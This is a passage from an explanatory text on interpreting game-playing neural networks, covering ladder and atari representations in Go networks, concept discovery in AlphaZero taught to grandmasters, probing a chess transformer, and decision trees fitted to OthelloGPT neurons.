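Channel 118 responds to stones that would break a ladder, whether or not there is one, so "ladder detector" would be the wrong name for it. When the experimenters moved one stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the network's preferred moves changed completely while the channel looked almost the same. It covers only one of the four diagonal directions, and each of the others appears to have a similar channel of its own.

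The experiment shows where the information is and that it influences the move, but it doesn't produce a rule. The experimenters traced channel 118 back to 154 combinations of layer and channel that help form it, but these reproduced only about 40 per cent of its effect. After the first few layers, the information spreads through much of the network.

Leela Zero doesn't seem to have an exact rule for atari. People have found positions where it fails to detect that a large group has only one liberty left. KataGo has a related weakness, and adversarial programs have beaten it by capturing a large ring-shaped group that it wrongly evaluated as safe. Both networks may rely on many overlapping rules of thumb that work for common shapes and fail for rare ones.

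They may also be tracking how many moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group, which matters more to strong players than the literal number of liberties. A group with two liberties can require three moves, because the opponent may first have to protect the stone that will fill one of them. A program extracted from such a network might test for "exactly one liberty" and still match the network's behavior in nearly every ordinary game, just as a Pong program that follows the ball matches a network that follows the opponent's paddle.

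### Crediting groups of stones

One can also change the board and leave the network alone, as Zhou and colleagues did when they removed stones to extract AND and OR rules from KataGo's value network. They scored each group of stones that recurs in many rules by adding up a share of every rule that contains all of it:

share = (stones in the group / stones in the rule) × effect of the rule

If three stones form a rule with an effect of 0.4, and also belong to a five-stone rule with an effect of 1.0, the group scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 in White's favour.

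Most of the rules Zhou and colleagues found at first involved many stones. This limits their use, because a rule about eight particular stones is unlikely to apply in any other position, while a three-stone rule often does. They traced part of the problem to boards where one side has far more stones. On these boards KataGo's estimate levels off, so removing another stone changes it very little. They subtracted the average estimate for each level of imbalance and penalised rules with six or more stones. The rules became simpler, but recovering KataGo's estimate now requires the correction as well as the rules.

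Even with simpler rules, a group's score shows only that the combination matters to KataGo, not which move it leads to.

### Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

Probes can only test for concepts that people already have. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many of these in DeepMind's AlphaZero, although it was trained without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that people lack.

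They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. What separates the two versions is something AlphaZero learned late in training, so it is more likely to be advanced. For each position, they ran AlphaZero's tree search and compared the line of play it chose with lines it considered and rejected. They then looked for a vector v, a list with one weight per activation, that satisfies

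v · z(chosen line, move t) ≥ v · z(rejected line, move t), for every move t

Here z is the activations after each move, and v · z is their weighted sum, as in a linear probe. Of the vectors that satisfy these conditions, the method picks the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which sets most of the weights to zero.

Suppose a layer had three activations, with values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 for the chosen line and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for the rejected one. A vector with weights 0, 1 and 0 gives the chosen line a score of 0.9 and the rejected line 0.4, so it represents something that the chosen line has more of. A vector of zeros would also satisfy the formula as written, so one has to exclude it, for example by requiring a minimum difference between the scores. The layer that Schut and colleagues used most has 16,384 activations, and a single comparison leaves many possible vectors. They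 narrowed these down by adding rejected lines that branch off at later moves. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

These vectors, unlike a program extracted from the network alone, reflect the tree search, because the search determines which line counts as better.

### Filtering by teachability and novelty

Many of the vectors described well-known ideas or fitted only one position. Schut and colleagues first tested whether each concept could be taught to another network:

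1. They searched for other positions in which the same vector separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. These serve as examples of the concept.
2. As a student, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20 per cent of the examples.
3. They trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the examples.
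4. They tested it on the remaining examples and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

In the plotted examples, students trained on a concept learned much faster than those trained on random positions. After fifty passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 further training steps of self-play to reach. Candidate concepts were kept only if a student could be found that did not yet know them, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

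The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded AlphaZero's activations on positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They then tried to rebuild every concept vector from each set separately, and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's set gave the smaller error for every number of directions used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

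A concept that passes is novel only in the sense that it fits patterns in AlphaZero's games better than patterns in human games. A player might still recognise it as a new use of familiar ideas.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the concepts. They first tried puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on those concepts. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each round. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

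| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

The study had no comparison group that saw AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, so the grandmasters may have learned that these puzzles tend to have surprising answers rather than learning the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players this strong look for surprising moves anyway. The experiment with student networks is stronger evidence on this point because it included a comparison with training on random positions.

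In a puzzle for one of these concepts, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated it to e3. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, which let White sacrifice the queen a few moves later for a long-term advantage. Another puzzle for the same concept has a quiet queen move and a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting weaknesses to improve the placement of pieces, but they admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common.

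There is also some evidence that AlphaZero uses such vectors. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that strengthening a concept's vector inside the network helped it solve more puzzles that match the concept.

### What a vector and a tree each leave out

A concept vector can group positions even if they have no piece on the same square. A decision tree can do this only if its inputs allow it, as the patterns in the board-game trees of Soemers and colleagues do. But a vector only scores a position, and the rest of the network and the search have to turn that score into a move. In the chess study, the grandmasters had to work out for themselves, from AlphaZero's solutions, when and how to apply the idea.

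A decision tree gives a move for every position, so researchers can measure its fidelity and, if it is small enough, prove properties of its play. They can do neither with a vector alone. However, a tree doesn't show which of its tests belong to the same idea.

Rules written in terms of a network's concepts could combine the advantages, provided the concepts are still present when the network chooses a move. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that they are. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, they probed for six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts, in a transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level without search. Accuracy reached 80 to 85 per cent in the early layers but fell to between 50 and 65 per cent by layer 15 of 18, and guessing would give 50 per cent. In the Go networks, terms from players'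 comments were easier to find in later layers, so the pattern may depend on the game, the type of network or how people label the concepts.

Lomasov and colleagues also took probes trained on ordinary chess and tested them on positions from Chess960, in which the pieces start in random places. The probes' accuracy for knight outposts fell from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract ideas, but the probes themselves may have learned something specific to ordinary positions. Either way, a rule that relies on a probe would fail in unfamiliar positions.

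### Decision trees for single neurons

The clearest combination of the two approaches so far comes from Othello. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies a network trained to predict legal moves. It fits a small tree to each neuron rather than one tree to the whole network. Each tree predicts how active its neuron is from the state of the board. The inputs are facts such as "this square holds an opponent's disc", so the trees' tests need no numeric thresholds.

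In Othello, a move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. Many of the trees contain part of this rule, in the form "this square is empty, the next one on the diagonal is theirs and the one after that is mine". In one layer, trees with at most four tests on any path explained over 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

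Singh and colleagues then tested whether the network depends on the neurons that the trees explain well. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced these neurons with the trees, but its accuracy fell sharply when they removed the neurons. They also switched off only the neurons for one pattern. Away from the centre of the board, this lowered the probability of the matching move by an average of 0.062 if that pattern made the move legal, and by 0.031 if a different pattern did. The probability fell almost to zero in 7.7 per cent of the first group of cases and 0.8 per cent of the second. The network therefore uses these neurons, but it usually has other ways to recognise the move.

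These rules explain only which moves are legal. The network learned from random games, so it has no strategy to extract. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies an agent that does have a strategy, though its task is tiny. The agent has to discover which of two hidden rules assigns shapes to buckets, so it tries a bucket and switches if the answer is wrong. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features matched specific actions under a specific hidden rule. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applies this kind of decomposition to Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs.

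No one appears to have published rules built on such features for a strong Go network. One way would be to train probes for a dozen concepts and give their outputs to a tree-building algorithm. The tree could contain a test such as "ladder_works is at most 0.62", where the feature's name is readable but the threshold is again arbitrary. A threshold of 0.5 would at least mean "more likely than not", if the probe's outputs are reliable probabilities.

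Patching could test such a tree. If the tree selects a move because a ladder works, overwriting the network's activations for the ladder should make the network switch to the move on the tree's other branch. If the network still plays the same move, the tree's explanation is wrong, even if the tree matched the network's choice in every recorded game.
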